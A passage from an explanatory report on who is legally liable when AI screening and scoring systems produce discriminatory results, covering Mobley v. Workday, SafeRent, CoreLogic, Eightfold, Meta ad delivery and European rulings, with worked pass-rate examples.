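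A duty to keep records would preserve evidence that companies might otherwise delete or never create. One complaint in *Mobley* was that Workday had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. American mortgage lenders already have to report data on their lending, and Chien and colleagues describe how this helped borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023. The borrowers could cite a government study of racial disparities based on the public data before they had received anything in discovery. But mortgage data shows lending outcomes, not the lender's intent. Records that help prove intent would also have to include a developer's old models and prompts, the alternatives it rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them. People who know that an outsider may read their reasons will word them carefully, but a reason written at the time is still harder to invent than one produced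 for a trial.

Regulators can demand documents without first persuading a court that discrimination is plausible. After customers complained that the Apple Card gave women less credit, New York's financial regulator investigated. The bank that issued the card could identify the factors that led to each complainant's result, such as debts or missed payments, and the regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

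Privilege can block regulators too. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the leading American case on corporate privilege, the Supreme Court let a company withhold from the tax authorities questionnaires that its lawyer had sent to managers. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to test their models and report the results, because a report written for the government is not a confidential request for legal advice.

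## When does liability reach the developer?

When a developer sells version B to a hundred employers, the employers choose whom to interview, and legislators wrote most American discrimination statutes with such decision-makers in mind. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability mainly cover employers, employment agencies and unions. Credit law covers lenders. The Fair Housing Act is broader because it mostly forbids practices without listing who might commit them, and renters have used it against the tenant-screening company SafeRent. Someone who wants to sue the developer of a hiring tool has to fit the developer into an existing category or find a different law.

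| Route to the developer | What the claimant has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of the employer | The employer handed the developer part of its own job, such as rejecting applicants | The developer says the employer kept the decision |
| Employment agency | The developer regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers | Screening people who have already applied is not finding them |
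| Aiding and abetting, under some state laws | An employer discriminated, and the developer knew and gave substantial help | Proof of knowledge |
| A statute that names developers | The developer broke a duty in that statute | Few such statutes exist |

### The agency ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley has tried the first three routes against Workday, without suing any of the employers that rejected him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support any of his theories about Workday's role, but she let him file another. She later accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

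Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability statutes do the same. Judge Lin read this to mean that a company is liable if an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software rejected some applicants and recommended others, which is a large part of hiring. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office. She relied partly on an appeals court ruling that held an outside company liable as an employer's agent for calculating pensions from mortality tables that favoured men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the pension company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

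Her ruling doesn't cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

The best argument for the ruling came from a hypothetical that Lin put to Workday's lawyer. In the hypothetical, a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but its customers don't. The lawyer acknowledged that applicants could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Without agency liability, then, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had deliberately sold a discriminatory tool. The rejected applicants might still have a disparate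 impact claim, but it would be against the employers the vendor had deceived.

Mobley's other theories of liability failed. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because such an agency "procures" workers, which Lin took to mean finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. Workday now has a product that searches for candidates, called Fetch, which brings past applicants to recruiters' attention and might fit that definition better. But Lin had rejected the employment-agency theory a year before Fetch became part of the case.

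Mobley's claim under California law that Workday aided and abetted discrimination failed because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew about it. This kind of claim suits intentional bias much better than emergent bias, because a developer that never tested version B could truthfully say it didn't know. Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule against knowingly helping someone else to discriminate.

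Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim in the same order, which left a disparate impact case against a company that had hired none of the people involved.

### One system or thousands of decisions?

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective, a group that people must opt in to under the age statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the collective as applicants aged 40 or over since 24 September 2020 whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test at this stage a "low bar". Mobley had to make substantial allegations that the group's members had something important in common, but didn't yet have to prove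 them.

Workday objected that there was no common policy because each employer decides whether to switch on the AI features. Lin answered that the recommendation system was itself the policy. Statistics could answer whether it disadvantages older people for the whole group, even if the effect is larger at some employers than at others. The women in *Dukes* lacked a question that could be answered for their whole group. But Lin excluded anyone screened only by criteria the employer had chosen, for the same reason she had excluded the spreadsheet.

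Workday also said it doesn't recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a person marked "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. She left the parties to work out whether "good" would count too.

The group could be very large. Workday said employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, though this includes applications its AI never scored. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the lawsuit. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants scored by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. In December she approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation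 Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next asked Lin to follow the two federal appeals courts, both in other regions, that don't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. It pointed out that Congress had considered an amendment to cover applicants but never passed it. It also relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Earlier rulings in favour of applicants had drawn on the EEOC's reading of the age statute.

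Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026, HR Dive reported. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Bussing adds that *Loper Bright* still allows judges to agree with an agency. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of the case was finished, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The March order also dismissed two sets of claims but let the claimants rewrite them. One set relied on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, but the claimants had not connected their rejections to California. The other came from a woman with asthma who had survived cancer. She had not explained how Workday's software could detect either condition, and Bussing doubted that it could.

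Her new complaint offered the explanation that software can infer poor health from periods of medical leave, or from a work history that looks like treatment followed by recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example, which makes the claim close to version C. Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June, but much of that dispute was about whether the claimant had permission to add the new allegations, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a proxy claim would fare at trial. Still, a penalty for employment gaps may be easiest to challenge on the basis of disability. The federal disability statute forbids selection criteria that "tend to screen out" disabled people unless the employer can justify them, and its wording refers to an individual as well as to a group.

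The California claims survived too. The claimants now alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools at its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough for California law to apply even to people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. Law360 reports that at an earlier hearing she called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries.

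Her ruling drew on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a California Supreme Court case about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. Kristina Raines said she lost a job offer after declining to answer one of its intrusive health questions. The court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it carries out regulated activities on an employer's behalf. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin applied this to software, holding that Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability.

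This is much better for claimants than aiding and abetting, because they no longer have to prove that a particular employer broke the law or that Workday knew. In Britain, by contrast, an agent is liable under the Equality Act only if its conduct also amounts to a breach by the employer it acted for.

Lin struck out two additions to the complaint because the claimants had made them without permission. One was a race claim by an Asian American applicant, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

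### Workday's case

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday also opposed the claimants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Their recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court would have to judge separately for each job whether it acted as an agent. The claimants challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, Fetch, and Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job. Two companies built these features and trained them on different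 data, so Workday denies that they form a single system.

Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also compares the outcomes reported in the claimants' own declarations. They had applied to 112 employers that used at least one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that used none, and they reported being rejected or hearing nothing from both groups.

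That comparison weakens the inference that got Mobley past the motion to dismiss in 2024, when Lin relied partly on the number of his rejections. If employers without the AI also rejected everyone, a long run of rejections is weak evidence about the AI. But the comparison doesn't show that the AI is fair. Most applications fail, so testing that would require the pass rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

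The missing age data is a serious problem for the claimants, though not entirely their fault. Workday's customers own the applicants' data under their contracts with Workday. In 2025, Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years.

In a statement to HR Dive, Workday called the claims false and said that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". It added that its technology considers only qualifications and never protected traits. The second point answers a claim like *Manhart*, but not one about proxies, because version C also uses only what is on the CV.

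Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Every ruling against the company so far has been about what the claimants may try to prove.

### How much of the decision must the developer make?

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, defends the agency theory and tries to define its limits. Chang starts from *Loper Bright*. The EEOC had supported Mobley in 2024, but in January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. The agency theory might now be hard to defend if it depended on the EEOC's views, but Chang argues that it depends on the word "agent" in Title VII. The statute doesn't define that word, and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that an undefined legal term normally keeps its common-law meaning.

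Under the common law, someone becomes an agent when they and a principal agree that they will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. An employer that signs a contract with a screening company clearly wants the company to act for it. Control is harder to establish, because the employer can't see how the model reaches its scores and couldn't supervise it in real time. The screening company could therefore argue that it is an independent supplier, not an agent.

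Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it never uses it. A client can't tell a lawyer exactly how to argue, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or end the contract. This reply has some merit, but the customers of most software companies can do similar things, including the users of a spreadsheet, so control alone would make nearly all of those companies their customers' agents.

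Chang distinguishes Workday from the spreadsheet by "decisional weight", meaning how much of the decision the employer has handed over. A tool that rejects applicants before a human sees their applications has the most weight, and a searchable database with no scores has none. Recommendations fall in between. If recruiters almost always follow them, Chang would treat the vendor as an agent, even though the recruiters are formally free to disagree.

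This test seems right in principle, but it makes the developer's status depend on how its customers use the product. Suppose two employers buy version B. At one, recruiters interview the 20 applicants with the highest scores and never open the other files. At the other, they read every CV and glance at the score afterwards. The developer would be an agent of the first employer and perhaps not of the second, although it sold both the same product. That helps Workday's argument for judging agency job by job. Lin wrote in 2025 that the question of disparate impact was common to the group however much weight employers gave the recommendations, but she may find it harder to say the same about agency.

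Workday has also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin and Chang both convincingly distinguish that decision on the ground that the Ninth Circuit wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, whereas Workday is a large company.

Another objection is that liability would cripple the software industry. Chang points out that recruiters and staffing agencies have lived with similar liability for decades, that the test exempts companies that only supply tools, and that vendors and customers can agree by contract who pays. The fairness of such a contract depends on each side's bargaining power. A large employer may get the vendor to promise compensation, while a small one will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

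California has partly settled the matter under its own law. Regulations from October 2025 define an agent as someone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all accept the theory, which Chang treats as strong evidence that it is sound. The lawyers' agreement should count for little, because they rewrote their complaint after Lin told them which theory worked.

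### A claim that needs no proof of bias

Applicants are suing another hiring-software company, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law, without alleging discrimination. They filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

The federal act regulates companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The company that compiled the report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate, and let the applicant see and dispute it. If Eightfold's evaluations of applicants count as such reports, the claimants could win by proving that the company did not meet these requirements. They would not need pass rates,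 a comparison group or evidence of anyone's intent. For a wilful violation, the act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of any loss.

Chang suggests that the lawyers took this approach because Eightfold only makes recommendations to human recruiters, which would make it harder to call the company an agent. The lack of accessible data on bias would be an equally good reason.

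The claimants still have to show that the act applies. Eightfold could argue that it doesn't compile reports and only supplies software that employers use to assess their own applicants. Even if the claimants win, the ruling would not prohibit bias, since a company could send the right notices and keep using version B. But applicants would learn from the notices that a model had scored them, which most people who might sue under Title VII never find out.

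### Further upstream

Many screening companies now build on a general-purpose language model that another firm trained. Suppose the developer of version B writes a prompt for such a model to rate each CV, and the model rates women lower because of something in its original training. The model's provider may have had more influence on the bias than anyone else, yet it is the hardest company for an applicant to reach with a legal claim.

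If the provider has published the model's weights, Chang would rule out agency, because the provider has no agreement with the employer and may not know that the employer exists. The case for agency is stronger if the provider runs the model on its own computers and every CV passes through them, but the employer still has delegated nothing to it directly. An agent can appoint a subagent to do part of its work, but a provider hardly agrees to screen applicants for an employer just by answering millions of unrelated prompts a day.

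The provider would probably compare its model to Lin's spreadsheet. The comparison works if the prompt tells the model to check whether each applicant holds a nursing licence. It works less well if the prompt asks which applicants seem most promising, because the model then supplies the criteria as well as applying them, which a spreadsheet never does.

Chang also cites *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued over false statements ChatGPT made about him to a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. On Chang's reading, the journalist remained the decision-maker, because he wrote the prompt, read the answer and realised within about 90 minutes that it was false. But *Walters* was a defamation case, and a recruiter who sees only a low score has no comparable way to notice a mistake.

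Proving aiding and abetting would be difficult too. A provider that reads the research knows that language models can treat otherwise identical applicants differently, but the research doesn't tell it that a particular employer is breaking the law. American product liability law mostly compensates physical injury and damage to property, so it offers little for a lost job. The screening company might be able to recover money from the provider under their contract, unless the provider's terms exclude it. The provider's position changes if it sells its own hiring product, because it is then doing the same thing as Workday.

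### Dividing responsibility

Asking what the developer and the deployer each controlled, knew and could have tested is more useful than asking which of them is responsible for a biased result. Choosing one usually oversimplifies, because each may have contributed something the other could not.

| | Controls | Is likely to know | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Original training and later adjustments | How the model behaves in general | Paired CVs with typical hiring prompts |
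| Screening developer | Inputs, prompt, scoring and release | How the product works and which features customers use | Paired CVs on the finished product, and pass rates across customers if contracts allow |
| Employer | Whether to use the product, the pass mark and the role of recruiters | What the job requires and who applied | Its own pass rates, and whether scores predict performance |

The pass mark is a good example of shared control. Suppose version B's scores follow a bell curve for each sex, with an average of 60 for men and 57 for women and a standard deviation of 10. The developer is responsible for that three-point gap. What the gap does to women depends on the employer:

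| Pass mark | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

The screen comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule with the lower pass mark but fails it badly with the higher one, although the model is unchanged. The employer might truthfully say that it only wanted a shorter list, and the developer might truthfully say that it never recommended a pass mark of 70. But the developer could have worked out this table before selling the product, so it should at least have warned its customers. An employer that ignored the warning would have much less of an excuse.

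A company that learns of a problem in this way often still can't fix it. In version D, the developer knows about the gap and its customers don't, so most of the responsibility should fall on the developer. If it tells them, those that keep using the model share the responsibility. But only the developer can retrain the model, and disclosing the gap in the small print shouldn't free it from that duty.

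The ability to test also depends partly on the companies' own choices. A small employer often can't tell a real gap between groups from chance, but a developer that combines results from all its customers usually can. Workday's contracts generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders otherwise. There are good privacy reasons for such terms, but if a developer could escape responsibility by agreeing not to look, every developer would have a reason to adopt them. A developer could instead ask its customers for anonymous totals by group, which would reveal any gap.

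An applicant can rarely find out which company caused which part of the harm, so it would be fairest to let her recover in full from either company and leave them to divide the cost. Colorado's AI statute has its own rule for allocating fault between developers and deployers. Under the federal statutes, an employer remains liable for its hiring practices even if a vendor is also liable, and the contract between them will often determine who finally pays.

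## In which cases has a biased result been enough?

Courts and regulators have ruled against biased algorithms several times without asking whether anyone intended the bias, but most of those decisions are European. In the United States, similar claims have usually ended in settlements in which the company admitted nothing. A ruling on the evidence establishes what happened and what the law requires. A settlement shows that the company preferred paying to continuing the case, and a claim that survives a motion to dismiss shows only that the conduct would be unlawful if the allegations were true.

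### Rulings on the evidence

The delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its Italian riders and let them book shifts in that order. The best-ranked riders could book from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. A rider lost points for missing a booked shift or cancelling it less than 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. Three unions argued that this punished riders for going on strike. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna agreed and found indirect discrimination on the ground of belief, which in Italian law covers union activity. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000.

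The unions won without statistics on how many shifts strikers had lost, because the harm to strikers followed from the rule itself and Deliveroo had not explained its ranking well enough to rebut the claim. The court noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for some accidents and technical faults, so it had chosen to ignore every other reason for an absence. But the court didn't have to decide whether anyone at Deliveroo had wanted to hurt strikers.

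In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England ruled against a police force without finding that its software was biased. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice. British public bodies must consider how their policies could affect people with protected characteristics. The court held that the force had breached this duty because it had never made sure that the software performed equally well for all races and both sexes. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but said that neither the secrecy nor having an officer check each match released the police from their duty.

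*Bridges* therefore concerned a failure to look for bias, regardless of intent. The ruling applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, and the manufacturer was not a defendant. But a British police force now has a legal reason not to buy software if the vendor refuses to let the force test it.

The most important American ruling since mid-2025 favoured the vendor. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. Her landlord rejected him in April 2016 because of a report from CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn, and Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection. Arroyo sued CrimSAFE's vendor, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, arguing that rejecting tenants over criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic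 applicants.

She lost after a ten-day trial and an appeal. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that CoreLogic did not cause the denial of housing. The landlord had chosen which offences counted, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, and it could still accept an applicant with a record. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut had awarded Mikhail $4,000 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the appeals court reversed that award.

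The ruling helps future claimants in one way. The trial judge had held that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic, but the appeals court said the Act doesn't exclude any type of defendant, so a screening company can be liable if it causes the denial. Still, the landlord and the vendor can each blame the other. The landlord had told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The landlord had already settled with Arroyo.

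### Decisions by regulators and equality bodies

Advertisers on Facebook can choose an audience (targeting), and Meta's algorithm then selects which members of that audience see the advert (delivery). The campaign group Global Witness tested delivery by buying job adverts in the Netherlands without targeting by gender. According to Meta's own figures, adverts for mechanics went almost entirely to men and adverts for receptionists almost entirely to women.

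In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, decided that Meta had discriminated by sex. The skewed audiences for job adverts were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The finding did not require proof that Meta intended women to miss adverts for mechanics. It is one of the clearest findings against a company over an algorithm it built itself, but the Institute cannot issue binding decisions or impose fines.

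DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. It used a risk score to decide which students to investigate for fraud. Younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers had helped contest fraud accusations had a migration background. Later analysis of official statistics confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often.

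DUO did not use ethnicity in the score, and its staff had based the criteria on assumptions about fraud rather than learning them from data. The responsible minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the method was discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no adequate justification for the distinctions it drew. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The case resembles the hand-written form of version C because staff chose each criterion, apparently without meaning to single out an ethnic group.

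Both Dutch findings rested on effects that nobody had justified, whereas the 2018 Finnish credit decision concerned a company that openly used sex and language as factors in lending.

### Settlements without an admission

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* is the best-known American settlement over an algorithm's effects. SafeRent scores prospective tenants from 200 to 800, based on information such as their credit history, debts and past evictions. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent and a 16-year record of perfect payments, according to Bains. The landlord rejected her because her score was too low and said it could not override the result. She had to take a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

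She and another Black tenant argued that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and people with vouchers. Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented them, points out that public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, but the score ignored this. So part of the alleged problem was that the developer had left these payments out of the model.

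In July 2023, a federal court let the applicants' housing claims proceed even though they had no figures on whom SafeRent's customers rejected (*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, FindLaw). The court relied on credit data for the whole population. The median credit score was 612 for Black, 661 for Hispanic and 725 for white consumers, and the shares with poor, or "subprime", scores were 45.1%, 31.5% and 18.3% respectively. The court reasoned that a screen relying heavily on credit history would predictably reject more Black and Hispanic applicants.

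A simple calculation shows how strong that inference is. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score and nobody else, 54.9% of Black consumers, 68.5% of Hispanic consumers and 81.7% of white consumers would pass. The Black pass rate would be 0.67 times the white rate, which fails the four-fifths rule, and the Hispanic pass rate would be 0.84 times the white rate, which satisfies it. But SafeRent's score also uses other information, and the people who apply for a particular flat may differ from the general population. The figures were enough to let the case continue, but they would have been weak evidence at trial.

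According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. The court replied that the housing statute concerns the consequences of an action rather than the actor's intent. According to the complaint, landlords chose a minimum score but could not change the algorithm or see how it weighed each factor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al* records that the federal government had also supported applying the statute to screening companies.

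In November 2024, the court approved a settlement of $2.275 million. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for applicants with vouchers, and landlords must certify that an applicant has no voucher before requesting a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that nobody may treat the settlement as evidence of fault or of the truth of any allegation.

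It is hard to say whether the applicants would have won. SafeRent's predecessor, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won the case about CrimSAFE, so much the same business won that case and paid to settle this one. The applicants had a better argument about causation than Arroyo did, because landlords could adjust CrimSAFE's criteria but not SafeRent's formula, although the landlord did set the minimum score. Mahon Scoles identifies another risk for the applicants. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether people can challenge a housing policy whose unequal effect comes from existing demographic patterns, and the gap in credit scores existed long before SafeRent used them.

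The student lender Earnest settled with the state of Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Its formula for refinancing loans had judged applicants partly by the average default rate at their college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, which the state said created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

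Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement contains no admission. Besides alleging disparate impact, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* accuses Earnest of failing to test its models and of building a later model to replicate earlier decisions that the state considered arbitrary. Until 2018, underwriters could override the formula, and some had discussed their colleagues' biases in internal messages. The state alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair. That standard covers carelessness as well as knowledge, so the state did not need to show that anyone wanted to reject Black applicants.

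Earnest must now test its lending models every year, keep an inventory of them and store records of each decision for four years. It also agreed to stop using the college default rate, though it had already removed that rate from its refinancing formula in September 2017. The testing duties are likely to matter more because they also apply to models Earnest has not built yet.

The Justice Department's case against Meta over housing adverts combined intent and effect. In 2022 the department alleged that Meta had let advertisers choose audiences by protected characteristics, and that Meta's delivery algorithm also relied on them. Chien and colleagues report that Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. That is a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size, and Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

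In a more ambitious technical remedy, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who were eligible to see a housing advert with those who actually saw it, and then reduces the difference. If women were half of the eligible audience but 65% of the actual one, for example, the gap would be 15 percentage points. A later agreement set targets for the end of 2023. The gap should be no more than 10% for about 92% of housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. The remedy measures only results, regardless of what the department could have proved about Meta's intentions.

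### Claims that have survived a motion to dismiss

In a third case about Meta's adverts, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., alleges that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit college adverts to Black users and public college adverts to white users. Students at for-profit colleges often end up with more debt and lower salaries. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California had reported a similar pattern in 2024, after buying pairs of adverts for the two types of college and comparing who saw them.

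Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the lawsuit as the first over Meta's education adverts, and one of the few to focus only on delivery. It differs from cases in which an advertiser asked to exclude a group. If the allegations are true, Meta's own system produced the skew.

Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had no valid claim and that Meta was immune under Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what others post. Judge Yvonne Williams found none of Meta's arguments persuasive and let the whole case proceed on 24 July 2025, according to the Center's *Behind the Scenes*. The claim rests on the District's human rights and consumer protection statutes, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025). The human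 rights statute covers practices with a discriminatory effect, so the Center may not have to prove intent.

But the Center's lawyers have gone beyond alleging biased effects. In the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, one of them accuses Meta of "using race" to deny people equal access to information about colleges. According to the complaint, Meta also acknowledged in a January 2023 report that outside researchers had raised concerns about its delivery system. This would help to prove that Meta knew about the bias, though not that it intended to discriminate.

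Homeowners suing the insurer State Farm have reached a similar stage. They allege that its algorithms flag Black customers' claims as suspicious more often, so those customers face more scrutiny before the company pays. A ruling on a motion to dismiss can't establish that the homeowners' allegations probably have merit, though Chien and colleagues write that the homeowners have shown this. *Mobley v. Workday* has also got past a motion to dismiss.

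### Fifteen American enforcement actions

Chien and colleagues searched two legal databases for American cases up to 16 May 2025 and reviewed 88 results, some of them duplicates. They also searched more widely for agency investigations and unpublished cases. They found 15 lawsuits, complaints and investigations in total, but don't claim the list is complete, because American courts and agencies keep separate and incompatible records.

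By their count, seven of the 15 had ended in settlements and five were still pending, including the CoreLogic appeal. One was closed, a court had dismissed another, and New York's investigation of the Apple Card had found no unlawful discrimination. None had produced a final judgment that an algorithm discriminated. One of the settlements, iTutorGroup's, concerned alleged intentional bias, so not all seven are examples of liability for effects.

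The researchers identify five problems on which computer scientists could help investigators more:

- Finding an equally accurate model that discriminates less. The insurer Allstate agreed to a new pricing algorithm in 2007 after customers alleged racial discrimination, but the settlement documents don't explain how it was developed.
- Tracing bias from one score to the next. SafeRent's score used credit histories, so any bias in those could pass into decisions about housing.
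- Measuring the effect. Regression analysis was enough for the Apple Card, but Meta's delivery system required a new way of comparing audiences.
- Working with incomplete information. Investigators may have to reconstruct an old model from fragments of code and logs.
- Coping without data on race or sex. Allstate did not record its customers' race, which made it impossible to notify the people covered by the settlement directly.

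Meta's settlement deals with the last problem by estimating race from surnames, locations and census data. These estimates are uncertain for any individual, and their errors carry over into the measured gap between groups. A company could argue that a small gap came from these errors, so the method is more useful for monitoring large audiences than for deciding whether one person suffered discrimination.

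### What the outcomes rested on

The cases above differ in what the claimant or regulator relied on and in whether the defendant had built the system, and both differences matter for developers.

| Case | Outcome | Basis | Who built the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo | Court ruled against it | Effect | Deliveroo, for its own riders |
| South Wales Police | Court ruled against it | Failure to check for bias | A manufacturer that was not a defendant |
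| CoreLogic | Court ruled in its favour | Effect | CoreLogic, for landlords |
| Meta job adverts | Non-binding decision against it | Effect | Meta, for its own platform |
| Dutch student grants | Regulator found discrimination | Effect | The grants agency |
| SafeRent | Settlement | Effect | SafeRent, for landlords |
| Earnest | Settlement | Effect and failure to test | Earnest, for its own loans |
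| Meta housing adverts | Settlement | Effect and intent | Meta, for its own platform |
| Meta education adverts | Pending | Effect and alleged use of race | Meta, for its own platform |

Five of the nine cases rested on effect alone, and the company won one of those. Three combined effect with something else, and *Bridges* required neither an effect nor an intent. So a biased result can be enough, but in this group only the Bologna court has ruled against a company for the effects of its own algorithm. No court in the group has ruled against a company that sold a biased system to others. The SafeRent case came closest, but the company settled before anyone had tested the evidence.

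The main reason seems to be causation rather than intent. Deliveroo and Meta run their algorithms on their own platforms, so neither could say that a customer had made the decision. A vendor usually can, and CoreLogic won with that argument even though the court accepted that the statute could cover vendors.

*Bridges*, Earnest and the Rite Aid case suggest a different basis for responsibility, the failure to test. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image in five days, and false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, treated Rite Aid's inadequate safeguards as an unfair business practice, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The commission did not have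 to prove that Rite Aid meant to single out anyone, and it did not have to meet the three-step test for disparate impact.

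## Which current laws require intent and which regulate results?

Most of the decisions above applied statutes that predate the use of AI models to screen CVs. Several American states have since written rules specifically for AI, which differ on whether intent is required. Texas punishes developers only for bias they intended. Most of the other states below regulate results, though Colorado and Connecticut do so mainly through their older discrimination laws. The EU's AI Act makes looking for bias a separate duty, but that duty has not yet taken effect.

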